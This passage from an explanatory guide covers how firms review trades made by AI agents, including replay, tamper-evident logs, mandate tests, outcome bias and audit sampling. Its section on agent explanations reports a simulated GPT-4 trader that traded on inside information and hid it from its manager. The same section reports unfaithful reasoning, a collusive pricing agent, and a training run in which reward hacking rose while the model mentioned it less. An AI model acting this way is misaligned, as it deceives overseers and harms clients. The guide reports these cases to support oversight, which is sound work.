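With a full record, a reviewer can replay a decision by running it again from the saved inputs and comparing the result with the original. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, sets out what the reviewer has to specify, including the model, the prompt, the tools, the software that interprets the model's answer, and the rule for when the agent stops. The tools should return their saved results, because with a fresh quote for ROAR, the agent would be making a different decision. If the agent asks for something it didn't look up the first time, there is no saved result to return, so the firm needs a rule for this case, such as stopping the replay and noting where it diverged.

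Even a careful replay can produce a different result. A language model generates its output in small pieces, normally picking each at random from several likely ones. A firm can reduce or turn off this randomness, but small differences in how the vendor's servers do the arithmetic can still change which piece the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

The vendor may also have changed the model, which Ren and colleagues warn can happen without notice. If the ROAR replay ends without a purchase and the record doesn't identify the exact version, a reviewer can't tell whether the decision was unstable or the model had changed. If the vendor has retired the old version, a true replay is impossible, because running the inputs through its successor shows only what the successor would do.

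Khatchadourian measured how often replays agree, using synthetic compliance and data-correction tasks rather than trading. On the data-correction task, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

Newer models show a similar gap. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 cases, three times each, in July 2026. On average, 94% to 95% of runs reached the most common decision for the case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, defined by the tools used, their inputs and their results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes using slightly different terms across its three runs. One run found nothing and the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases, yet all three reached the same decision. A reviewer who compared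 only the decisions would not have known that the runs had different evidence.

The number of replays affects the result too. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. The firm should set the number of replays in advance and report the share that matched the original trade. If the agent buys ROAR in nine of ten replays, the original purchase was typical of it. If it buys in two of ten, the client got an unusual decision and the reviewer should look for the reason. Neither result shows whether the trade was within the mandate, because an agent that misreads an article the same way every time will match in every replay.

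A replay also depends on a complete log. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the saved logs of 48 runs. Agreement between runs stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from each. Checking whether the logs included the tools the task required caught only 24 of the 48 incomplete logs. Comparing the logs with a second record, kept by the software that ran the tools, caught all 48. It makes sense for a firm to keep such a second record and reconcile tool calls as it reconciles trades.

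### Storing records so that changes show

A record is poor evidence if someone could have edited it unnoticed. Firms can make storage tamper-evident with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. If each record includes the hash of the record before it, anyone who alters the ROAR record has to recompute every later hash to hide the change. Even that won't work if an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash. The firm can't recover the original record from its hash, so it also needs a backup.

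The agent should not have permission to change its records. Ren and colleagues treat any record the agent can rewrite as the agent's own testimony, however detailed.

In the US, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order records for three years. Brokers that store them electronically must either use media that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original if a record is altered or deleted. EU investment firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but algorithmic trading is not on its list of high-risk uses.

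Broker recordkeeping rules clearly cover the order, but Ren and colleagues point out that it is less clear whether those rules cover the agent's prompts, the documents it retrieved or the changes to its memory. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms may want to store prompt and output logs and track model versions, but this is not a retention rule. The sensible course is to keep the whole decision record for as long as the record of the order it explains.

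Obtaining the whole record may be harder than storing it. When the agent comes from an outside provider, as in the first version of Robinhood's product, the broker has one part of the record and the provider has the other. A reviewer will have a complete record only if someone arranges beforehand to combine them.

### Why the agent's explanation needs testing

The stated reason is the only part of the ROAR record supported solely by the agent's own account, yet reviewers will be tempted to start with it because it is the easiest part to read. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be fluent and plausible without describing what led to the trade. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, warns of "ex post rationalization", in which a model invents a strategic reason for a random failure.

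The best-known example is from 2023, when Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader in a simulated firm. As Ren and colleagues recount, the researchers pressured the model to perform and gave it inside information about a stock. In most runs GPT-4 traded on the information, and it then usually hid this from its manager. Forbidding illegal trades in the strongest terms nearly eliminated them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would do this, but they show that a reviewer who relied on the trader's report would have passed an illegal trade.

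Later studies suggest that explanations can be wrong in more ordinary ways. Ren and colleagues describe a 2025 study of financial classification tasks in which the inputs that models said mattered did not match those that had driven their answers. In a 2025 contest between six models trading cryptocurrency with real money, one test found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

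A reviewer also shouldn't assume that honest reasoning means good conduct. Ren and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents set prices in a simulated market. The most collusive model stated its cooperative intent openly, though its reasoning was otherwise unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price.

An explanation can also be sincere but badly supported. In AStockArena, annotators checked each rationale against the material the model had when it traded. They confirmed that the model had misused a source or neglected an important fact at 63% of the 1,070 points where models traded, and could not decide at another 3%. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return of the 13 models, 10.8%, but had confirmed or undecided problems at 65% of its trading points, so profit was not a reliable guide to the quality of a model's reasons. All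 13 models are older than today's leading ones, which may do better.

Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose results are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score without doing the task properly) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while its use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout.

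This was one small run that didn't involve trading. Still, a firm that buys a model rarely knows in detail how the vendor trained it, so if an agent's explanations become cleaner after an update, the firm should not conclude that the agent's trades have improved.

A reviewer can still use an explanation by breaking it into claims and testing each one. The agent said that ROAR's contract should raise revenue and that the holding would stay below 5%. The account state and the control results confirm the second claim. For the first, the reviewer can check whether the saved article reports a new contract at all.

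It is harder to establish whether the contract prompted the purchase, but replay can help. The reviewer runs the decision ten times with the article and ten times without it. If the agent buys nine times in each set, the article probably made little difference, and the reviewer should look for another cause, such as a standing instruction in the prompt. If purchases fall from nine with the article to one without it, the result supports the agent's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a prompt with no news in it may make the agent less likely to buy anything.

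## Testing one trade against its objectives and risk limits

A complete decision record shows a reviewer what the agent did and what information it had. The reviewer also needs tests that the trade can pass or fail, but many mandates contain none. For example, if a client asks for "moderate growth", no calculation can show whether buying 180 shares of ROAR fits that preference.

### Turning "moderate growth" into tests

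Suppose a 52-year-old client has $200,000 in a retirement account and wants moderate growth until retiring at 65. Before the agent places any trades, the firm and the client agree on what this means:

| Part of the mandate | Testable statement | Data the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Stocks and stock funds make up at least 50% of the account | Holdings and closing prices |
| Moderate | Stocks and stock funds make up no more than 70% | Holdings and closing prices |
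| Moderate | No single stock exceeds 5% of the account immediately after a purchase | Holdings, cash and the price at purchase |
| Moderate | No options, short sales, borrowed money or funds that use borrowing | A list of products and their features |
| Until retirement | Purchases over 12 months total no more than half the account's average value | Trade history |

Somebody has to choose the numbers and write down why, because the word "moderate" doesn't imply 70% or 5%, and another firm could defend 60% and 3% for the same client. eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the US rule on brokers' recommendations, contains a useful checklist. Its definition of a customer's investment profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. For example, a client who has to pay for a new roof next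 spring needs a minimum cash balance, and one who works for a chip maker may want a lower cap on technology stocks.

Even a numerical limit needs a definition. For the 5% cap, the reviewer adds the purchase to the value of the ROAR shares already in the account, then divides by the value of the whole account, including cash. If the account holds $4,000 of ROAR, the agent can buy at most $6,000 more. The firm also has to decide whether to count ROAR shares the client owns through a fund, and whether to count unfilled orders.

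A holding can also rise above 5% of the account without any trade. If a $9,800 position gains 10% while the rest of the account stays flat, it goes from 4.9% to 5.4%. The cap in the table applies only after a purchase, so this rise is not a breach. If the cap applied at all times, the firm would need to set a deadline for selling the excess.

Part of the mandate will still require judgement. A company whose only product is an unapproved drug could pass every test in the table and still be a strange choice for moderate growth. The firm could add rules on company size or profits, but each new rule would also block some sensible purchases. At some point the firm does better to ask a reviewer a written question, such as whether a careful adviser who knew this client could have made this purchase for the reason given. Examples of earlier trades that passed and failed will help, as will the option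 to answer "can't tell". Two competent reviewers may still disagree, so the firm should report these results separately from breaches of numerical limits.

### Seven tests in order

The client's account holds 80 shares of ROAR, worth $4,000 at a price of $50.00. The agent buys another 180 shares for $9,000, and a reviewer later applies seven tests to the trade. The reviewer tests the agent's authority first because, without it, the agent should not have placed any order. The reviewer tests execution after the decision to buy, so that a good price doesn't influence the assessment of that decision.

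To test authority, the reviewer checks that the agent had permission to trade the account when it placed the order, and had any approval the mandate required. If a client disconnected the agent at 10:00 and it placed an order at 10:02, the trade is an exception even if it was sensible. The firm's own record of permissions is better evidence of authority than the agent's log.

The reviewer then checks that the mandate permits the product. Looking up the product by its identifier is safest, because a fund with "growth" in its name may use borrowing to double the market's daily moves. The list of permitted products should come from outside the system that let the trade through. In 2007 the asset manager Western Asset put a private investment into the accounts of nearly 100 retirement-plan clients, although such plans were not allowed to hold it. The cause was a coding error in the firm's compliance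 system, according to National Law Review's *Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Charges Investment Adviser with Violations* (2014), so a reviewer who relied on that system would probably have passed these trades. By the time anyone found the error, the investment had fallen sharply in value. The firm did not promptly tell its clients, and agreed to pay more than $21 million to settle the SEC's charges and a related Department of Labor matter.

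The reviewer should also check risk limits independently, by recomputing the figures from the broker's statement and an outside source of prices instead of copying the pre-trade control's results from the decision record.

To judge whether the trade fits the objective, the reviewer considers the product alongside the rest of the account. SEC examiners plan a similar check on investment advisers over the next year. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that they will compare a product's liquidity, volatility, time horizon, projected performance in different markets and costs, including exit costs, with the client's profile. If a trade has already failed for breaching a limit, the reviewer should not fail it again here for the same reason, because that would count one fault twice.

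The next test is whether the information behind the decision was accurate, recent and relevant. An agent that buys on last year's results fails, even if this year's turn out to be much the same. It can also fail by missing something a routine lookup would have found, such as a merger the company announced an hour earlier.

To assess the trade's execution, the reviewer compares the price it received with a benchmark suited to the order's size, or uses implementation shortfall if delay or unfilled shares could matter.

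Finally, the reviewer checks for conflicts of interest by asking whether the firm or the model's vendor stood to earn more from this trade than from a comparable one. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020) suggest monitoring recommendations of the firm's own products, products that pay it more, and securities it sells from its own inventory. An AI agent earns no bonus, but its prompt or product list may still steer it toward the products that pay the firm most.

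A conflict like this may not show in the trade itself. In June 2026 the SEC settled with Foundations Investment Advisors, an adviser whose clients received a model portfolio from another company. Foundations had failed to disclose that its chief executive had an interest in that company's profits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2026* (2026). A reviewer could not have learned this from the price or size of any purchase, so the firm has to give reviewers a list of who pays whom.

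The ROAR purchase gives these results:

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Mandate in force; no approval required for an order of this size | Pass |
| Permitted product | US-listed stock | Pass |
| Risk limits | ($4,000 + $9,000) ÷ $200,000 = 6.5%, against a cap of 5% | Fail |
| Fit with objective | Large, profitable company; the stated reason suits a 13-year horizon | Pass |
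| Information | Company results from that morning, quoted correctly | Pass |
| Execution | Filled at $50.00 when the best offer was $50.02 | Pass |
| Conflicts | No payment to the firm or vendor connected with ROAR | Pass |

One failure makes the trade an exception, even though it passed the other six checks. The purchase was too large by $3,000, or 60 shares. According to the decision record, the pre-trade control calculated 4.5% and let the order through. It divided the $9,000 order by the value of the account and left out the shares the client already owned. A reviewer who copied the 4.5% would have missed both the breach and the faulty control, which would let the agent buy another $9,000 of ROAR the next day.

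Three weeks later ROAR trades at $56.00, and the client has gained $1,080 on the 180 shares. The trade is still an exception. The 60 excess shares contributed $360 of the gain, but they would have added $360 to the loss if the price had fallen to $44.00. The client had agreed to the cap to limit that kind of loss.

### Why the reviewer should not see the profit

A reviewer who knows about the $1,080 may be reluctant to criticise the trade. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision.

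In the original experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

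Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the unsuccessful one higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but as a group they had rated the successes higher.

Another of the experiments is closer to trading because its choices involved money, such as giving up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. The participants knew the odds, and Baron and Hershey told them to assume that the person choosing had no other relevant information. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated this gamble an average of 7.5 when it paid off and −6.5 when it didn't. Across the gambles, they gave the better outcome the higher rating in 60.0% of pairs and the lower rating in 11.9%.

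These studies were small, and each participant saw both outcomes of a decision. Many students in the medical experiment remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. On the original seven-point scale, participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was larger when a physician had made the decision (1.10 standard deviations) than when the patient had (0.77).

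Telling reviewers to ignore the profit is probably not enough. Only 44 participants in the replication said the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research in which people's trust in financial agents depended on random investment results.

The participants were students and online volunteers, not compliance staff. Professionals who work through written tests may do better, particularly on the arithmetic, because 6.5% is more than 5% whatever the stock does next. Outcome bias is a greater danger in the tests of fit and information, where a reviewer has to weigh reasons, and a risk that seemed acceptable in November can look reckless once the price has halved.

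The firm should therefore hide the trade's outcome from the reviewer. A program can build a review file that leaves out everything after execution, including prices, news and account balances. The reviewer records a result for every test before anyone looks at later prices to work out what an exception cost the client. A program or a second person should calculate implementation shortfall, since it may depend on the closing price.

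This won't always work. A reviewer who follows the market may remember that ROAR jumped in November, and one who handles complaints can usually guess that the client lost money. It would help to assign trades to reviewers who don't know the stock, and to mix trades that drew complaints with randomly chosen ones.

Outcomes are sometimes evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. A large loss on a trade with gaps in its decision record therefore deserves a closer look. Outcomes over many similar decisions can also show whether someone's estimates are accurate. Suppose an agent buys 400 stocks and each time estimates a 70% chance that the price will rise within a month. If only 190 rise and the market as a whole does not fall, its estimates were poor,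 although no single loss proves that.

### Recommendations, including those the client rejects

When an AI system recommends a trade and a person decides whether to make it, the recommendation needs its own review. Regulation Best Interest sets the US standard for brokers' recommendations to retail customers, meaning people who invest for personal, family or household purposes. A broker must act in the customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made", so the legal test also excludes later profits.

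The rule doesn't cover every message in a trading app. SEC staff consider whether a customer could reasonably view the message as a "call to action", which is more likely if the firm has tailored it to that customer. If an agent in a broker's app proposes $9,000 of ROAR to one customer, beside an approval button, the message seems to fit this description. But these staff answers date from 2020, have no legal force and were not written with such agents in mind. In the staff's view, a customer who receives a recommendation can't waive the rule's protections, which would limit what a broker could achieve with a disclaimer.

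The broker must first understand the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis to believe that it could suit at least some retail customers. The broker must also have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits the particular customer, given their profile. These are separate tests for a reviewer too, since an agent that recommends a product it has misunderstood fails the first even if the product suits the client.

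The reviewer should check how old the profile is and what is missing from it. Proskauer's *SEC Staff Issues Bulletin on the Care Obligations of Advisers and Broker-Dealers* summarises staff guidance that firms may need to update profiles regularly and, if information is unavailable, should consider carefully whether they understand the investor well enough to give advice. Missing information matters because a language model can easily fill the gap with a plausible guess. If the profile gives no retirement date but the agent's explanation mentions a 13-year horizon, the reviewer should find out where the 13 years came from.

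The rule's text mentions costs but not alternatives. SEC staff still expect both brokers and advisers to consider reasonably available alternatives, according to Proskauer. SEC examiners will look at how brokers do this and whether they weigh costs, according to Almazora.

Suppose the agent recommends putting $30,000 into a stock fund that charges 0.65% a year, while the firm also offers a nearly identical fund at 0.05%. The difference is $180 a year, or $2,340 over the 13 years to retirement, before any growth. The more expensive fund could still be the right choice if it offered something this client needed. The decision record should show that the agent compared the two and why it preferred one. The reviewer only has to check that the agent considered the obvious candidates, not search the whole market for a better fund.

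A recommendation has to comply when the firm makes it, even if the customer rejects it or places the trade through another broker. SEC staff say that a customer with an account at the firm "uses" a recommendation by being in a position to accept or reject it.

The reviewer applies the same tests to a rejected recommendation, except the execution test. To check the limits, the reviewer takes the account as it stood at the time and calculates what it would have held if the client had said yes. If the client rejected the $9,000 ROAR purchase, the recommendation still fails, because accepting it would have taken the holding to 6.5%. The client's reason for saying no is worth recording, but a refusal doesn't show that the proposal was bad, since the client may have turned down a good one or not read it.

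The reviewer should not see later prices here either. In Baron and Hershey's money experiment, people also rated a choice more highly when the option not taken turned out badly. A reviewer who sees that ROAR crashed after the client refused to buy it may judge the recommendation too harshly.

Leaving out rejected recommendations can make an AI system look better than it is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and clients reject 200 of them. Reviewers find fault with 8 of the 800 accepted ones (1%) and 30 of the 200 rejected ones (15%). The agent's own fault rate is 3.8%, and the 1% is the rate after clients have screened its recommendations. A firm that used the 1% to justify dropping the approval step would carry out faulty trades that clients would have rejected.

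Rejected recommendations never appear in the broker's list of executions, so the firm has to draw them from the system that displayed them to clients. It should also count them separately, because the exception rate covers only trades.

### What to count as one trade

An agent's activity doesn't always come in neat single purchases, and the way a reviewer divides it can determine whether a breach is visible.

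Suppose the agent decides to buy 5,000 shares, and an execution algorithm splits this parent order into 60 smaller child orders. The agent made one decision, so the reviewer should test the parent order against the mandate. Counting each child order as a trade would give this decision 60 times the weight of a purchase executed as a single order. Child orders are the right unit for checking whether a particular market filled orders slowly or at bad prices.

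Risk limits apply to positions, and a position can build up across several parent orders without being visible in any one of them. Suppose the $200,000 account holds no ROAR, and the agent places ten separate orders of $1,200 for it in one day. The pre-trade control uses a list of holdings from the previous evening, so it calculates a position of 0.6% each time and passes all ten orders. By the close, the account owns $12,000 of ROAR, or 6%. A reviewer who checked any one of the ten orders against the same list would also pass it.

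A running total shows that the eighth order takes the holding to $9,600, within the cap, and the ninth takes it to $10,800, above it. The ninth and tenth orders are therefore exceptions, both caused by the outdated list. The firm should decide beforehand to count them this way, because a reviewer could also count one exception or ten.

The day's net position would have revealed this breach, but it can hide others. If the agent buys $15,000 of ROAR in the morning and sells $8,000 in the afternoon, ROAR makes up 7.5% of the account at noon and 3.5% at the close, assuming a steady price. Under a cap that applies after every purchase, the morning trade is a breach that the closing figures don't show.

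Other problems take months to appear. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive, even if each is in the customer's interest when viewed alone. SEC staff point to established signs of excessive trading:

- the turnover rate, which compares purchases with the average value of the account
- the cost-to-equity ratio, which divides a year's trading costs by that average value and so gives the return the account must earn to break even
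- in-and-out trading, in which the account sells a security and soon buys it or something else, again and again

Suppose the agent buys $10,000 of some stock on each of 250 trading days and sells it the next day, and each purchase and sale together cost $20. Every purchase is within the 5% cap, and the cost is only 0.2% of the amount bought. But over the year, purchases total $2.5 million, which is 12.5 times the value of the account, and the limit is half its value. The costs total $5,000, so the trades must earn 2.5% of the account's value to cover them.

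A reviewer can start with one parent order and pull up everything else the agent did in that account over a set period, such as the previous 30 days, with a running total for each position. Checking the turnover limit requires a full year of trades, but a program can calculate turnover for every account without waiting for a reviewer.

### Comparing early profits across accounts

Some breaches are visible only when a reviewer compares several clients' accounts. An adviser may buy a block of shares for many clients and divide it among their accounts afterwards. An adviser who waits to see how the price moves can put winning trades into favoured accounts and losing trades into the others. This is called cherry-picking, and each trade could pass a review of only the account it ended up in.

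Comparing first-day profits across accounts can reveal cherry-picking. The SEC used this method against a former adviser named Carlton, according to Financial Planning's *SEC: Ex-Cetera advisors netted millions from yearslong 'cherry-picking' schemes*. Nearly 70% of the trades in Carlton's own accounts were profitable, compared with 14% of those allocated to clients. Carlton's trades gained an average of 0.5% on the first day, while the clients' trades lost an average of 2.1%. The SEC said the likelihood of such a gap arising by chance was "nearly zero". In another case, an adviser named Burleson made $1.8 million in first-day profits while clients lost more than $2.8 million, according to Investment Executive's *SEC settles adviser ‘cherry picking’ case*.

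First-day profits are informative because the adviser can see the early price move before choosing an account. Profits over a year would depend much more on later events, which no one could know when dividing up the trades.

A firm can run the same test on an AI agent's trades. For each purchase, it calculates the percentage change from the purchase price to that day's close, then averages the results for each account. Suppose about half of all purchases show a profit by the close, but in one account 45 out of 60 do. If each purchase had an even chance of showing a profit, the probability of 45 or more doing so would be about 1 in 15,000.

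That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Stocks often rise and fall together, so the 60 purchases are not independent. Comparing 400 accounts also raises the probability of finding at least one such result by luck to nearly 3%. The account's mandate could provide an innocent explanation too, if it permits products that other accounts can't hold. The firm should next compare accounts that bought the same stock on the same day.

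An AI agent could treat clients unfairly without anyone intending it. Suppose it buys ROAR for 40 accounts one after another, always in order of account number, and its own buying pushes the price from $50.00 to $50.20. The first client pays 0.4% less than the last, and the same clients get the lower prices every time. Each price may have been the best available at that moment, so all 40 purchases could pass the execution check. The comparison of first-day returns would show the pattern, and the firm could fix it by giving every account the average price.

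A record of the intended allocation is better evidence than returns, which are indirect. In June 2026 Western Asset, the firm behind the retirement-plan error, agreed to pay a $100 million penalty over alleged cherry-picking by its former co-chief investment officer, Ken Leech. The firm did not admit the SEC's findings. According to Morrison Foerster, Leech placed orders by telephone and did not record the intended allocation before or at the time of the trade. A week after the settlement, Leech pleaded guilty to obstruction over testimony to the SEC.

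Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update June 2026* (2026) describes Western Asset's written policy, which required staff to complete allocations by the end of the day. That left hours in which prices could move. Some staff knew that Leech allocated late, but the firm never assessed whether market movements had influenced the allocations. A firm that uses an AI agent can avoid this by having the agent record each account's share of an order before sending it, with a time stamp the agent can't change. If the order fills only partly, the firm can divide the filled amount in the recorded proportions. A reviewer then has to explain only the trades where the final allocation differs from the recorded one.

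## Drawing a random sample and reading the result

The seven tests show whether one trade is an exception. If a person needs half an hour per trade to apply them, reviewing all 20,000 trades the hypothetical firm's agent makes in a month would take 10,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time. The firm has to judge the month's trades from a sample of a few hundred instead.

Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices and payments, and a firm can borrow their rules. For audits of US-listed companies, the rules are in *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Most other US audits follow a standard from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), explained in its *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017). The two bodies' requirements are similar, according to *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover,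 2015), a survey of six large international audit firms. Both standards were written for financial audits, but the same statistics apply to AI-initiated trades.

The AICPA accepts that a single test of an automated check may be enough, because ordinary software treats every transaction the same way until someone changes it. A firm can test its pre-trade controls this way if it also tracks changes to them. An AI agent is less consistent, as Khatchadourian's replays showed. One good trade is weak evidence that the next will be good, so the agent's trades should be sampled as a clerk's work would be.

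### Why alerts can't supply the rate

Suppose the firm's alerts flag 60 of the month's 20,000 trades, and reviewers find that 30 of the 60 are exceptions. The rate of 30 in 60 applies only to trades that looked suspicious enough to flag. Dividing 30 by 20,000 gives the month's exception rate only if all 19,940 unflagged trades were fine, which nobody has checked. The count also depends on the alert settings, since tightening a threshold raises the number of alerts even if the agent is trading exactly as before.

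The same problem affects trades that a reviewer picks by judgement. An experienced reviewer who picks the 50 strangest trades will probably find more exceptions than a random draw would. But the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* tells bank examiners that with a judgmental sample "they cannot make an inference about the entire population". The firm can look for faults and still draw conclusions about all 20,000 trades by reviewing all 60 flagged trades and a random sample of the other 19,940.

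Scrolling through a list and clicking on trades here and there is what auditors call haphazard selection, not random selection. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allow it, despite some evidence that auditors struggle to pick without bias. For example, a tired reviewer might skip trades with long prompts, and those could be the ones the agent got wrong. A spreadsheet can draw a random sample in a few seconds, so there is little reason to select trades haphazardly.

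### Making the draw

The people who run the agent should not be able to predict the draw, or they could take care over only the trades that reviewers will read. But an auditor has to be able to repeat the draw later, to check that nobody swapped an awkward trade for an easier one. The firm can meet both needs in four steps:

1. After the month ends, the firm reconciles its records, exports the broker's list of AI-initiated trades, and stores a hash of the list so that any later change will show.
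2. Two people from different departments roll ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number, called the seed.
3. A program joins the seed to each trade's execution identifier, computes a hash of the result, and sorts the trades by hash. The first 300 are the sample.
4. The firm keeps the list, the seed and the program. Anyone who runs the program again will get the same 300 trades.

There must be only one seed, chosen after the list of trades is final. If 1% of the trades are exceptions, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 5% of the time. Somebody who tries 20 seeds, which takes a computer seconds, therefore has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gives a clean sample. Rolling the dice for the seed in front of a witness is an easy way to prevent this.

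Another common method is systematic selection, in which the reviewer picks a random starting point and then takes trades at a fixed interval. This works unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. If the agent always buys for the same 40 accounts in the same order and the reviewer takes every 40th trade, all 500 sampled trades will come from one account. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board warns about such patterns in *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), which follows the international standard. Sorting by hash avoids the problem because the resulting order is unrelated to the trades.

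### How large a clean sample has to be

Suppose a reviewer examines a random sample and finds no exceptions. To work out what this rules out, let *p* be the exception rate. The chance that one randomly chosen trade is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean sample would be a surprising result for a system with an exception rate of *p* or higher. The reviewer can then rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

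*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the reviewer rounds the answer up to a whole trade.

| Exception rate to rule out | Trades to review, with no exceptions | Chance that 100 trades would contain no exceptions at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 299 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |

For small rates, dividing 3 by the number of trades reviewed gives nearly the same answer. A clean sample of 300 rules out rates above about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

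The last column shows why a round number like 100 can be a poor sample size. If 1% of the agent's trades are exceptions, the month has 200, and a reviewer who reads 100 random trades and makes no mistakes will still miss all 200 exceptions 37% of the time.

The PCAOB gives an example that fits the formula. Suppose an auditor will tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control and tests 60 items. The risk that the true rate is higher than 5% may be acceptably low if the auditor finds no departures, but may be too high if the auditor finds two or more. At a true rate of exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no departures only 4.6% of the time, but it would contain two or fewer 42% of the time.

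Audit firms often use even smaller samples. The settings reported to Christensen and colleagues imply between 22 and 59 items for a test of a control. The lower figure comes from tolerating a 10% exception rate with 90% confidence. Auditors' use of these sample sizes doesn't justify them for AI-initiated trades, because an auditor usually has other evidence about the same accounts, and a missed approval doesn't always mean a wrong figure. If the hypothetical firm found no exceptions in a sample of 59, it could still have nearly 1,000 a month.

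The number of trades in the population hardly affects how many the reviewer needs to check. The formula, which assumes a very large population, requires 299 reviews to rule out a 1% rate, and a population of 20,000 trades still requires 296. The reduction is larger for a 0.1% rate, which takes about 2,780 reviews, because the sample is then a sizeable share of all the trades. The PCAOB and the AUASB tell auditors that population size has almost no effect unless the population is small.

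A plan that allows no exceptions will often fail a good system. If the agent's true exception rate is 0.2%, a sample of 299 trades will contain at least one exception 45% of the time, and the firm then can't rule out a 1% rate. The firm could instead decide beforehand to review 628 trades and allow up to two exceptions. Passing that test also rules out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, and the same agent would pass 87% of the time. At half an hour per trade, the larger sample takes about 165 more hours to review, so the firm has to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth the extra time.

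### When the sample contains exceptions

Suppose the reviewer draws 300 trades and finds two exceptions. The best estimate of the exception rate is 2 ÷ 300, or 0.67%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 2.39%, or about 16 to 480 exceptions in a month of 20,000 trades.

The lower end of the interval, 0.08%, is the true rate at which the chance of finding two or more exceptions in 300 trades is 2.5%. The upper end, 2.39%, is the rate at which the chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5%. For rates outside the interval, the corresponding chance is even smaller. In Excel, the formulas are BETA.INV(0.025, 2, 299) for the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975, 3, 298) for the upper. In general, with *x* exceptions in *n* trades, the last two numbers are *x* and *n* − *x* + 1 for the lower end, and *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* for the upper. If *x* is zero, the lower end is zero.

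Many textbooks teach a simpler formula that adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the sample's exception rate. Here it gives an interval from −0.25% to 1.59%. An exception rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The simpler formula works well only when the sample contains a fair number of exceptions.

The firm's next step depends on the threshold it set in advance. If it tolerates a 3% exception rate, two exceptions in 300 are acceptable because the whole interval is below 3%. If it tolerates only 1%, the sample is inconclusive. The estimate of 0.67% is below the threshold, but a true rate of 2% could easily have produced the same result. The firm needs more reviews before it can claim that the agent meets the 1% standard.

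The same kind of interval can be used to check the earlier comparison between tasks, in which reviewers found 12 exceptions among 100 news-based trades and 9 among 900 rebalancing trades. The exact intervals are 6.4% to 20.0% for news-based trades and 0.5% to 1.9% for rebalancing trades. They are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Even the low end for news-based trades is more than twice the firm's 3% limit. A sample of 100 was enough to show this because the exception rate was so high.

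These intervals account only for chance in which trades were sampled, and they assume that every verdict was right. If a reviewer misses half of the exceptions, the interval will look just as precise but be centred on the wrong rate.

### Simple random, stratified and value-weighted samples

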